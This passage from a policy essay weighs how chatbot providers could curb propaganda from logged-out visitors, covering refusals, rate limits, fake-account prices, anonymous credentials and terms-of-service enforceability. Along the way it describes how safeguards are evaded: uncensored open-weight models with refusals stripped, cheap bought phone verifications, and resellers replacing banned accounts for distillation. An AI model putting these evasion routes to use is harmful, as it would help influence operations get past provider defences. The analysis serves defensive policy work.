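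A narrower rule would do less damage. A provider could refuse to write dozens of first-person comments from invented residents about one live local issue, but still help with a single comment, a speech or a list of arguments. This rule would block the tram opponent's request but not a retired nurse's request for help with her own comment. It would also block a novelist or a newspaper testing its comment filter, but such requests are probably rare. The opponent could still ask for the comments one at a time, but making fifty requests would take perhaps an hour instead of a few minutes.

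### Weaker models and fewer features

Providers commonly give people who don't pay a smaller model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), free accounts got GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, while most paying users got the larger GPT-6 Sol. Android Authority reported that when Google opened Gemini to signed-out visitors in 2025, it limited them to the default model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. These limits mostly save computing power. They do little to prevent propaganda, because DC Weekly produced it with GPT-3, which is far weaker than any of these models. To spoil the tram comments, a provider would have to make its free chatbot worse than GPT-3, and hardly anyone would want to use a chatbot that weak.

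Feature limits are more useful, because a campaign needs more than text. The Malaysian platform's operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for running their fake accounts and tracking the views each target received. They also loaded in millions of voter records. On a logged-out page without file uploads or programming tools, they could still have asked for pieces of code, but they would have had to assemble and test everything themselves. Withholding image generation also prevents a campaign from making fake photographs and cartoons on that page.

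These limits also inconvenience honest visitors fairly little, since anyone who wants to upload a file can open an account. However, the limits do not prevent the tram comments.

### Limits on volume

A limit on messages doesn't directly limit the number of comments. If a provider allows ten messages per session and the model writes fifty comments in reply to each, one session can produce 500. A limit on the total length of the replies would work better. Suppose each comment has 40 words and a session ends after 2,000 words of output. The tram opponent could still get fifty comments, but a campaign that wants 50,000 would need 1,000 sessions. An honest visitor with a few questions would seldom reach the limit, although someone who wanted help with a long essay would.

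Session limits have the same weaknesses as bans because the provider has to track usage by a cookie, an IP address or some other identifier. They still force a large campaign to start many sessions, which gives automated defences more chances to detect it.

A strict limit on logged-out ChatGPT visitors would also send heavy users towards free accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free accounts unlimited text chats, "subject to abuse guardrails" that it didn't describe. The announcement doesn't mention logged-out visitors. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) lists file uploads, image generation and voice among the features that remained limited. A campaign operator who reached the logged-out limit could get as much text as they liked by registering under a false name, though OpenAI would at least have an account to link the requests to.

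A provider could also slow its replies, answering a visitor's first few requests at full speed and then adding a growing delay, so that most people would never notice. The delay would frustrate someone making many requests in one browser window, but a program can run many sessions at once so the waits overlap.

Charging for bulk use would deter campaigns only at prices that ordinary users wouldn't accept. To make 50,000 comments cost $5,000, a provider would have to charge ten cents for each comment-sized piece of text. Someone who received twenty such pieces a day would then pay about $60 a month, more than seven times the $8 that OpenAI charges for its Go plan. At the low prices people are used to, assumed here to be one dollar per million tokens, the 50,000 comments would cost less than $3, because they come to about 2 million words, or somewhat under 3 million tokens.

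### What does a campaign lose when a model refuses?

The harm from a refusal depends on what the model would have added. Early research suggested that it mainly saved labour rather than adding persuasive power. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults about claims from six real propaganda articles of Russian or Iranian origin, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The researchers also had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic.

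Among people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with its claim. Agreement rose to 47.4% after the original propaganda and 43.5% after GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the figure was 45.6%, no longer significantly different from the original. When the researchers improved the prompts and chose the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. So with some human editing, even GPT-3 could match professional propagandists. But the participants were shown the articles in a survey and gave their opinions immediately. Getting strangers to read propaganda is a much harder problem, which better text only partly solves.

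Wack and colleagues studied a real operation before and after it adopted AI, collecting the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles from a few partisan outlets almost word for word. After that date the wording was new, and one of the first articles carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier months before the change. The researchers used those months as the baseline because output had dropped sharply just before the change, and comparing against that low period would have exaggerated the increase. The site also took stories from more sources, since the model could translate Russian ones and give mainstream ones the desired slant. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it reflects how many topics a typical article mixes, so it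 is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and people found the website equally credible whether they read older or newer articles. The operation had apparently used AI to publish more articles without making them noticeably worse. The researchers studied only one operation, though, and can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same week, such as its staff or budget.

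If GPT-3 had refused and DC Weekly had gone back to copying, the site would have had about 58% fewer articles. Most of its articles were probably there mainly to make the site look real. The operation's successes were a dozen or so invented stories that it planted among them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and the site could still have hosted that story with fewer articles around it.

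Writing may never have been the main expense for some disinformation operations. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 working on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and the campaign published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. That is only two or three pieces per person a week, so either the count misses much of the team's output or the team spent most of its time on other work, such as running the accounts.

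A refusal probably hurts a small commercial operation more. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. Such a firm might have no writers to do the work if a model refuses.

The tram opponent could write fifty comments without AI in a little over four hours, at five minutes each. AI would save most of that time and also make the comments more varied. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns have long posted one message from many accounts, because people are more inclined to believe what they hear repeatedly. Readers and moderators can spot identical messages. A person writing fifty comments in an afternoon will probably start repeating favourite phrases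 by the tenth, but a model can reword one message fifty times in seconds.

### Where a blocked campaign goes

The displacement argument is that restricting a hosted model does nothing to stop serious campaigns, because their operators will switch to an open-weight model that nobody can restrict. The stricter rules would then burden only honest users.

The best evidence for it comes from the same circle of Russian websites. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the campaign quickly set up similar sites, apparently part of a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. By September 2025, the network had created more than 300 websites since the start of the year, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The network was very likely writing its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama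 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund.

Recorded Future bases this on several findings. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed a French television crew a script that called software for running models locally. A login page for such models appeared at a web address linked to him, and some articles contained stray notes that fit a Llama model. In January 2025 Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and said that Russia should train models without a Western bias. His complaint suggests that the network moved away from Western models partly because of how they behaved, and not only because it risked a ban.

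Switching didn't take much hardware. The models that Recorded Future thinks CopyCop used have about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small models like these put propaganda within reach of small organisations and even individuals. Such models suit covert work because an operator may care more about deniability and uninterrupted access than about the best possible text.

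Uncensored versions are also easy to find, so somebody who wants propaganda from an open-weight model doesn't need to know how to remove its refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models with altered safety training. The researchers tested 20 representative models with unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and the modified ones with substantially more.

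Switching does have drawbacks. Recorded Future believes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why CopyCop's articles contained stray notes and badly formatted output. Such mistakes help investigators identify the sites. But DC Weekly published the same kind of notes when it used GPT-3, so careless editing is at least part of the reason. Newer open-weight models are much better than Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so this drawback is probably smaller now.

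The weaker model doesn't seem to have reduced CopyCop's reach. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale. The content that spreads is mostly deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers, which sympathetic influencers then share. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

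Displacement also makes investigation harder, because a campaign that runs its own model no longer sends a provider the prompts that might expose it. Providers therefore have a reason to watch some accounts for a while before cutting them off. This reason is weaker for logged-out visitors, since the provider can rarely link their sessions.

The displacement argument is largely right for a campaign with state funding, but much weaker for everyone else. The tram opponent has no server, no staff and probably no interest in learning how to run a model, even if that takes only an evening. Many people who misuse a free chatbot wouldn't bother if it took real effort, so a refusal may be enough to stop them.

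However, such a person is more likely to try another free chatbot than to download a model. Several are available without a login, so a refusal from one delays the opponent by a minute or so, and what the campaign can produce depends on the most permissive chatbot that is easy to find. If the main providers all refused to write comments from fifty invented residents at once, the opponent would have to ask for each comment separately, learn to run a model, or spend the afternoon writing the comments by hand.

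## What would requiring a login or an anonymous credential change?

Requiring a login would let a provider see which conversations came from the same user, but fake accounts are so cheap that this would hardly slow a professional campaign. Checking people's real identities would make accounts harder to replace, but it would also attach names to private conversations and shut out people without identity documents. Anonymous credentials could let a provider limit or even ban users without learning their names, though the systems that can ban someone after the fact are still research projects. None of these measures would prevent one-time misuse, such as an opponent of a tram line getting the model to write fifty comments.

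### What a fake account costs

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone, on the assumption that few people have more than one or two numbers. Other businesses keep large banks of SIM cards and sell the codes those cards receive. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what these businesses charge for more than 500 sites. In the year to July 2025, passing one phone check cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies,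 say researchers* (2025).

Cheap codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another, mainly because many sites recognise and block virtual numbers. If a buyer had to pay for the failures too, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time would cost about $1.24 per successful verification.

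The campaign of 50,000 messages that loses each identifier after 100 needs 500 accounts, which would cost $130 at the American price and $2,465 at the Japanese one. But a provider can't require Japanese phone numbers without turning away nearly everyone outside Japan.

Researchers found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp verification codes rose by 12% and 15% in the month before national elections, probably because influence operations were buying them. Both apps show a user's phone number to others, so a false persona needs a number from the right country. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook, where an account registered in Russia can pass as American. A chatbot doesn't show users' numbers either, so an influence operation can buy them from the cheapest country the provider accepts.

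### What accounts add, even fake ones

The largest published case of fake accounts at an AI provider involves distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

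That is nearly 700 exchanges per account. At 26 cents each, 24,000 phone checks would cost about $6,200, but the accounts must have cost more than that, since many would have had to pay for usage. A login requirement doesn't keep out an organisation with money and a reason to come back.

But the accounts also helped Anthropic work out who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and details attached to the requests pointed to particular researchers at the company. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. Some of this evidence, such as the timing and the network addresses, would exist without a login, but the payment details wouldn't. The traffic was also unusually easy to recognise, because it contained tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities, whereas a request for fifty comments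 about a tram wouldn't stand out.

Against an influence operation, accounts help the provider mainly by linking sessions. An account also has a history, and if new accounts start with tight limits, a banned operator has to build up another established account, not just get a new phone code. The provider can also require users to accept its terms expressly when they register, which gives it a clearer contract.

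### What wikis lost when they required accounts

The best evidence on the drawbacks of requiring a login comes from websites that anyone can edit, whose communities have argued about compulsory accounts for two decades. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis on Wikia, a company now called Fandom that hosts encyclopedias written by fans of games and television shows. Each wiki had let people edit without an account and then suddenly began requiring one, usually at the request of its own administrators. Hill and Shaw compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for whether it was already growing or shrinking.

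They estimated these weekly figures for a typical wiki:

| | Accounts optional | Accounts required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.64 | 8.12 | +22% |
| Edits that someone later undid completely | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text (each word counted once for every later version that kept it, up to seven) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

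Requiring an account worked very well against vandalism. But the typical wiki got rid of 34 bad edits a week and lost 208 acceptable ones, about six for every bad one. People who already had accounts also contributed less, apparently because edits by visitors without accounts had prompted them to join in.

The results varied a lot between wikis. Acceptable edits fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50, and the number of new editors fell on more wikis than it rose on. The wikis had also chosen the rule themselves, perhaps because they had more trouble with vandals than others. The method measures only the immediate effect, so it can't show whether the lost contributors came back a year later.

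Wikipedia still let people edit without an account if they agreed to have their IP address published beside the edit, according to its community newspaper, The Signpost (2021). By some measures, unregistered editors are responsible for as much as 97% of its vandalism. *Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, describes an experiment that invited people to create an account before editing. Although registration was optional, overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits, while new registrations tripled. A version that made it clearer that people could continue without an account still reduced productivity by 15%.

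A chatbot provider shouldn't expect to lose exactly a third of its logged-out visitors. Chatbot visitors want something for themselves, so they will probably put up with more than people who volunteer corrections to a wiki. They also don't inspire one another's contributions, as wiki editors do. But a login rule would probably deter a smaller share of campaign operators, who have a job to finish, than of vandals, who mostly act on a whim. The wiki results therefore support the worry that a login turns away many more honest people than dishonest ones, but they don't show how many visitors a chatbot would lose. Microsoft could help settle this by publishing how many people stopped using Copilot when it began to require a login.

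### Who loses access, and who loses candour

Requiring proof of real identity excludes more people than requiring a phone code does. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) cites estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Refugees are among those who struggle most to get and keep identity documents.

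Other people could pass the check but would stay away, or would log in and avoid sensitive requests. Someone with embarrassing symptoms or plans to leave a violent partner might not want to discuss them under their own name. In a country that punishes dissent, asking a chatbot to improve a critical article while logged in would be reckless. *ShadowBlock* (2025), a paper on ways to block anonymous users, warns that tying what people say online to their real identities could chill free speech.

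American law has long protected some of this anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 case about unsigned leaflets against a local school tax, the Supreme Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". The ruling restrains governments, so a private company can still ask for names. An unsigned leaflet hides who wrote it, but the fifty comments in the tram example are a problem because their invented residents also hide how many people wrote them. A rule against hiding that number doesn't logically require anyone's name, only some way of counting people.

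Users could stay anonymous to their readers if a provider knew their names but never published them, as long as nobody stole the records and no government demanded them. A provider that never collected the names has much less to lose or hand over.

People can also get around identity checks. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that criminals buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account shops by the security company DomainTools, lists a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with a category for those that had already passed China's real-name check. Campaign operators can still buy a verified identity, though it costs more than a phone code.

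### Laws that would require accounts or names

In October 2025, US senators led by Josh Hawley introduced the *GUARD Act* (2025), whose original text would have ended no-login access to general chatbots in the United States. It required everyone to make an account before using an AI chatbot, except for narrow tools that can discuss only one subject. The company would have had to verify each user's age with a government ID or something equally reliable. A typed date of birth wouldn't have been enough, and each violation could have cost up to $100,000.

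The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee had first narrowed the bill. In the version that reached the Senate's calendar in May, the account and age-check requirements apply only to an "AI companion", meaning a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction by persistently showing affection, by engaging with a user's emotional disclosures, or by posing as a character or a sentient being.

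A visitor who tells a chatbot about a divorce is making an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply might count as simulating an emotional interaction, even if the page forgets each conversation and can hardly simulate a lasting relationship. The digital-rights group EFF complains that the revised bill leaves important definitions unclear and that its methods of checking age, such as bank records or a verified app store account, still depend on real-world identity. Because the penalties are heavy and the definition is vague, a cautious company might require everyone to log in.

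The bill hasn't become law, and Congress also has rival proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child-safety measures in August 2026, some covering chatbots, and that these conflict with a package the House had already passed.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, argues that many of them copy ineffective measures from social media law, including age verification. How far these bills would affect no-login access depends on which products they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are lobbying to exempt some of their key products.

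These American proposals all aim to protect children, and none addresses propaganda. A law limited to companion chatbots would still let the tram opponent use other chatbots without a login, while a law covering every chatbot would end that access for everyone.

China has gone furthest towards requiring real names. Its rules on synthetic content, which took effect in January 2023, required providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone or ID number, and barred them from offering publishing services to unverified users. In 2024, as Adler and colleagues mention, two government agencies proposed a national system to link online activity to legal identity. It started in July 2025 as a voluntary scheme. But TechTactician could use Baidu's assistant without a login in September 2026, possibly because chatting with it doesn't count as publishing. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI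 and Anthropic have exposed used American models, which Chinese rules don't apply to.

### How an anonymous credential works

Apple and Cloudflare already use an anonymous credential system called Privacy Pass to help websites tell wanted visitors from bots. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it works.

Suppose a phone company vouches for its customers and allows each of them 20 tokens a day, and a chatbot provider gives one reply per token.

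1. The user's phone picks a long random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the company that issues the tokens.
2. The issuer checks that the customer has tokens left for the day, then signs the disguised number without ever seeing the real one.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and the signature together are the token.
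4. When the user sends a prompt, the phone hands over the token. The provider checks the signature and makes sure it has never seen that number before. If both checks pass, it answers and adds the number to its list of spent tokens.

A phone can remove the disguise from a token after the issuer has signed it, as a toy example with tiny numbers shows. The issuer publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55. The phone picks 8 as its token number and 3 as its disguise. It sends 8 × 3³ = 216, which leaves 51. The issuer signs by raising 51 to the power of 27, which leaves 6. The phone divides 6 by its disguise and gets the signature, 2. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, because 2³ = 8.

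The issuer has seen 51 and 6, and the provider has seen 8 and 2. Sharing these numbers wouldn't let them link the two pairs, because any other valid token could also have produced 51 if disguised differently. Real systems do the same with numbers more than 600 digits long.

The provider can therefore ration a user it can't recognise. The tram opponent would need until the third day to get fifty comments by asking for one at a time, but could get all fifty with one token by asking for them at once.

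Privacy Pass doesn't provide a way to ban people. A provider can refuse an abusive request, but it can't tell which other tokens belong to the same person, and the issuer can't cancel them. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets internet standards, acknowledges this limit. Its system supports rate limits but not lists of banned users.

An *anonymous rate-limited credential*, or ARC, is one of two newer designs that improve on single tokens. The issuer signs once, and the user's device derives a fixed number of tokens from that signature for each website. This saves a lot of data, because each ordinary token needs about half a kilobyte of messages. The same credential also works on many sites without letting them link the visits.

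An *anonymous credit token*, or ACT, works more like a prepaid card. It holds a balance, and after each visit the website returns a fresh credential with a new balance. A provider that notices abuse during the visit can return less, or nothing. But if a newspaper reports the tram comments a week later, the provider cannot tell which current credential belongs to their author.

In their current form, both designs require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare, for instance, works only on sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that any site can check are possible but require more computation. In June 2026, Cloudflare and the makers of the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers announced a related protocol called PACT. According to TechSpot (2026), a website should be able to use it to determine whether to welcome a visitor without learning who the visitor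 is or which other sites they have used. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the partners have given no release date.

### Banning someone without knowing who they are

A provider usually learns about an influence operation long after the chat has ended, so a ban is useful only if it can reach someone who is anonymous, offline and keen to avoid it. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this.

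Each user's device keeps a small record of its owner's standing, such as a reputation score. The user can change the record only by following the system's rules. Whenever the user does something, the device sends a mathematical proof that the record is in good standing, without revealing the record. It also sends a one-time ticket, which the provider stores with the resulting text.

If the text later turns out to be abusive, the provider posts a penalty against that ticket on a public list. Every device has to check the list regularly, say once a day, and apply any penalties to its own record. To use the model, a device must prove that its record is up to date and that its owner is in good standing, which it can't do if it has skipped a check or applied a ban. The provider can therefore ban the person who requested the text without learning who they are or which other texts they requested.

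Earlier systems made a user's device prove separately, for each text on the blocklist, that its owner hadn't written it, which became slow as the list grew. With zk-promises, a device deals only with its own tickets. In realistic tests, the device took less than a second to prove its standing, and the server took less than four milliseconds to check the proof.

For a chatbot provider, the reputation score might be more useful than the ban. Suppose a newspaper sends in a batch of suspicious comments, the provider matches them to stored replies, and the user behind each match loses one point. Anyone who loses ten points loses access. The retired nurse who asked for help with her own comment loses one point and keeps her access. The tram opponent used fifty separate sessions and loses fifty points, because the system counts one person's offences together without showing the provider that the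 sessions are linked.

Innocent people can also collect several flags, like the Dungeons & Dragons players whose conversations set off Anthropic's classifiers. A human reviewer would normally look at all of a user's conversations before imposing a penalty, but nobody can do that with this system because only the user's device can link those conversations. Shih and colleagues suggest softer penalties, such as probation, which seem much safer here than an automatic ban.

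The system is also some way from real use. The published software, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), carries a warning that it is only for performance tests and is full of security holes. The system's anonymity depends on users also hiding their network address and browser profile, since the provider could otherwise use these to link their visits. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that bans are useless if a banned user can start again with a new record.

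### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, propose a way to stop people from starting again. A *personhood credential* certifies that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. For example, a state might offer one to everybody with a tax number. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one.

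The holder has a separate pseudonym on each website. A chatbot provider would recognise the same user on every visit and could ban that pseudonym permanently, but neither the issuer nor any other site could connect it with what the person does elsewhere, even if they all pooled their records. The pseudonym would give the provider nearly everything an account does, and the user couldn't replace it for 26 cents. This approach is less private than zk-promises because the provider can read all of one person's conversations together, and people often reveal their identity in what they write.

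Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single government or company can decide who gets online. But each person can then hold a credential from every issuer, so with five issuers, a banned user could come back four times.

All these schemes move part of the problem to whoever hands out the credentials.

| Scheme | What the provider can do | What the issuer must get right |
|---|---|---|
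| Privacy Pass and ARC | Ration each user's requests | Give each person only one allowance |
| ACT | Ration requests, and cut the allowance during a visit | Give each person only one allowance |
| zk-promises | Penalise the author of a text after the fact | Keep banned users from getting a new record |
| Personhood credential | Recognise a returning user by a pseudonym and ban them | Give each person only one credential, and none to people who don't exist |

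In the phone company example, a customer with ten SIM cards might get ten allowances, so that credential would be little better than a phone code. A government is better able to count people, but Adler and colleagues warn that issuers might produce fraudulent credentials for their own purposes and that hostile governments might withhold credentials from dissidents. A provider with users all over the world would have to decide which governments to trust. If it rejected a country's credentials because the government there runs influence operations, it would also shut out the people living there.

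### Bought and borrowed credentials

Even an honest issuer can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. Bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" to appear if websites let people use a personhood credential without limits. They suggest that credentials should expire quickly, or that holders should periodically show the original document again. Banning a misused credential also discourages lending, since the lender loses access too, but that matters little to somebody who never uses chatbots and needs the money.

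A large campaign wouldn't need to borrow many credentials. If a provider let each person generate 100 short pieces of text a day, which is generous but not absurd, a campaign could produce 50,000 comments in a month with 17 credentials. The Chinese "cyber special operations", which reportedly had 300 staff in a single province, wouldn't have to borrow any. Using their own credentials, those employees could produce the same number by generating fewer than six comments each a day. A rate limit low enough to stop them would be too low for ordinary users.

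Personhood credentials are therefore most useful against one person or a small firm that would otherwise run thousands of accounts. Adler and colleagues mainly want to see them on the sites where people post. If the newspaper allowed one comment per credential under each story, the tram opponent could still get fifty comments from the chatbot but could post only one. The newspaper would have to introduce that rule, because the chatbot's provider doesn't control the comment page.

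## Does a visitor who never logs in agree to the terms?

In the United States, a visitor who never logs in can accept a chatbot's terms by sending it a message, if the page makes the terms hard to miss and says that sending a message counts as agreement. In August 2026 a federal court found that Grok's chat page fell short of this standard. Even if the visitor agrees, copyright law may override some of the terms, and the terms don't bind other people who later receive the chatbot's text.

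### What a contract needs

A contract between the opponent of the tram line and the chatbot's provider requires notice of the terms, an act that shows assent to them, and an exchange. The exchange is usually easy to establish. Here, the provider writes the fifty comments, and the opponent promises to follow its rules.

A contract can still fail if one side's promise is empty. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, an August 2026 case, tenants had ticked a box to accept a rent-payment site's terms, so nobody disputed notice or assent. But the terms also bound people to whatever version was in force on the day they visited, and let the company change them without warning. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* explains that most of the judges on a federal appeals panel held the company's promise to arbitrate disputes illusory, because the company could escape it at will. The ruling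 applied Maryland law to an arbitration clause, so it doesn't directly threaten a rule against disinformation, but a provider that claims to bind every visitor to whatever terms it has posted that day could face a similar challenge.

Notice and assent cause more trouble online. American courts don't ask whether a visitor read the terms, which hardly anyone does. They ask whether the site gave reasonable notice and whether the visitor did something that clearly signalled agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, distinguished three ways of presenting terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, summarise them:

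- *Browsewrap* terms are merely posted somewhere on the site, and courts don't enforce them.
- *Clickwrap* terms require the visitor to accept them expressly, for instance by ticking a box, and courts do enforce them.
- *Sign-in wrap* terms appear in a notice near a button, which says that going ahead means agreeing. The court put these "somewhere in the middle".

To decide whether a sign-in wrap binds a user, a judge considers how visible the notice on the page is, including its size, colour and position, and whether people expect that kind of dealing to come with terms. Someone opening an account expects terms more than someone making a single visit.

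The notice's wording also has to match the action the user takes. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, points out that a notice beginning "by continuing" may fail under *Chabolla* if the button beside it is labelled "sign up".

### What logged-out visitors see

On a chatbot page, the message box takes the place of the button. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article by the law firm FKKS, quotes a notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page that begins "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms". Grok's chat page has carried almost the same sentence. Both notices at least tie agreement to sending a message, which a visitor has to do to get an answer.

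The table places these pages on the *Chabolla* scale, with Perplexity (an AI search service) at one end and Claude at the other. Those two entries describe what Henderson and Lemley found in 2025. The last column is a judgement based on the cases in this section.

| Chatbot | How it presents its terms | Type | Would they bind a visitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No terms on the page itself | Browsewrap at most | Almost certainly not |
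| Grok | A faint notice at the bottom of the chat page | Sign-in wrap | Not according to the one court that examined this page |
| ChatGPT | A notice with an underlined link at the bottom of the home page | Sign-in wrap | Uncertain |
| Claude | Terms to accept when opening an account | Clickwrap | Yes, but its own page has no logged-out visitors |

Lawyers disagree about whether ChatGPT's notice is enough to bind a visitor to the terms. Henderson and Lemley think the notice clears what they call a low barrier. FKKS considers it little better than browsewrap in practice, because a visitor can send a message without ever looking at the notice.

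The Grok ruling makes that second view harder to dismiss. Austin Skaggs, a Californian who had opened a Grok account in September 2025, sued xAI in May 2026 for allegedly passing private information to third parties. xAI's terms required lawsuits to take place in Texas, so the company asked to move the case there. Judge Beth Labson Freeman had to decide whether Skaggs had agreed to those terms, either on the sign-up page or later on the chat page.

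Freeman decided he hadn't agreed on either. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* quotes the order at length. xAI had told the court that the notice on the chat page was directly beneath the text box. Freeman called this "patently untrue". The box was in the top third of the page and the notice at the very bottom, with nothing in between to draw the eye down. The links to the terms weren't underlined, and only their white lettering set them apart from the light grey text around them.

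Part of the ruling helps providers. Skaggs had argued that the chat page was plain browsewrap, where merely visiting a page is supposed to count as agreement. Freeman disagreed because someone who opens the chat page without sending a message hasn't agreed to anything. Sending a message can therefore count as assent if people can see the notice.

A logged-out visitor would have an even better argument than Skaggs that they never agreed to the terms. Freeman thought Skaggs should have expected terms because he had chosen to open an account when he didn't need one and had then used Grok repeatedly for sensitive matters. The tram opponent has no account and visits once. A court would have less reason to expect such a visitor to look for terms, so a notice that barely binds account holders might not bind the visitor.

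In October 2026 a court in the same district reached a similar result in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, where a man with a free Grok account complained about subscription charges. Goldman quotes the court as saying that a notice at the edge of a computer screen is easier to miss than one on a phone. The court also noted that xAI's sign-up page let people create an account without confirming that they knew of the terms. Goldman thinks the court overstated how clearly earlier cases support its decision, so the point isn't settled.

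Better design would solve most of this, so a weak contract with logged-out visitors is partly the provider's own choice. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, recommends a higher, bigger notice with links in a different colour. He adds that xAI could have avoided the whole argument with a checkbox. A provider could show a checkbox before a visitor's first message and form a clickwrap contract without knowing the visitor's name. This would add one click to each first visit, which companies resist because some people leave when a page asks them for anything.

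A badly designed page also matters less if the visitor knew about the terms. In two earlier cases that Elon Musk's companies won, the people suing had conceded that they had seen the terms. An anonymous campaign operator is unlikely to concede this, but the provider could create its own evidence. If the model refuses a request for fifty fake residents, cites the rule and links to the terms, a visitor who then rephrases the request would struggle to claim they didn't know about the terms. The provider would still have to show that the person it was suing had made the requests.

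### Meta v. Bright Data

The leading case on visitors who don't log in is about *scraping*, the automated collection of data from websites. Bright Data, an Israeli company, is one of the largest scraping firms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had once paid it to scrape other companies' sites. In December 2022 Meta told it to stop scraping Facebook and Instagram, according to McCarthy's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*. Bright Data responded by closing its Meta accounts and ending its contracts with the company. Meta sued for breach of contract, arguing that its ban on scraping still applied.

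Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data on 23 January 2024. He found no evidence that it had scraped anything while logged in, so the case depended on whether Meta's terms covered people who weren't logged in.

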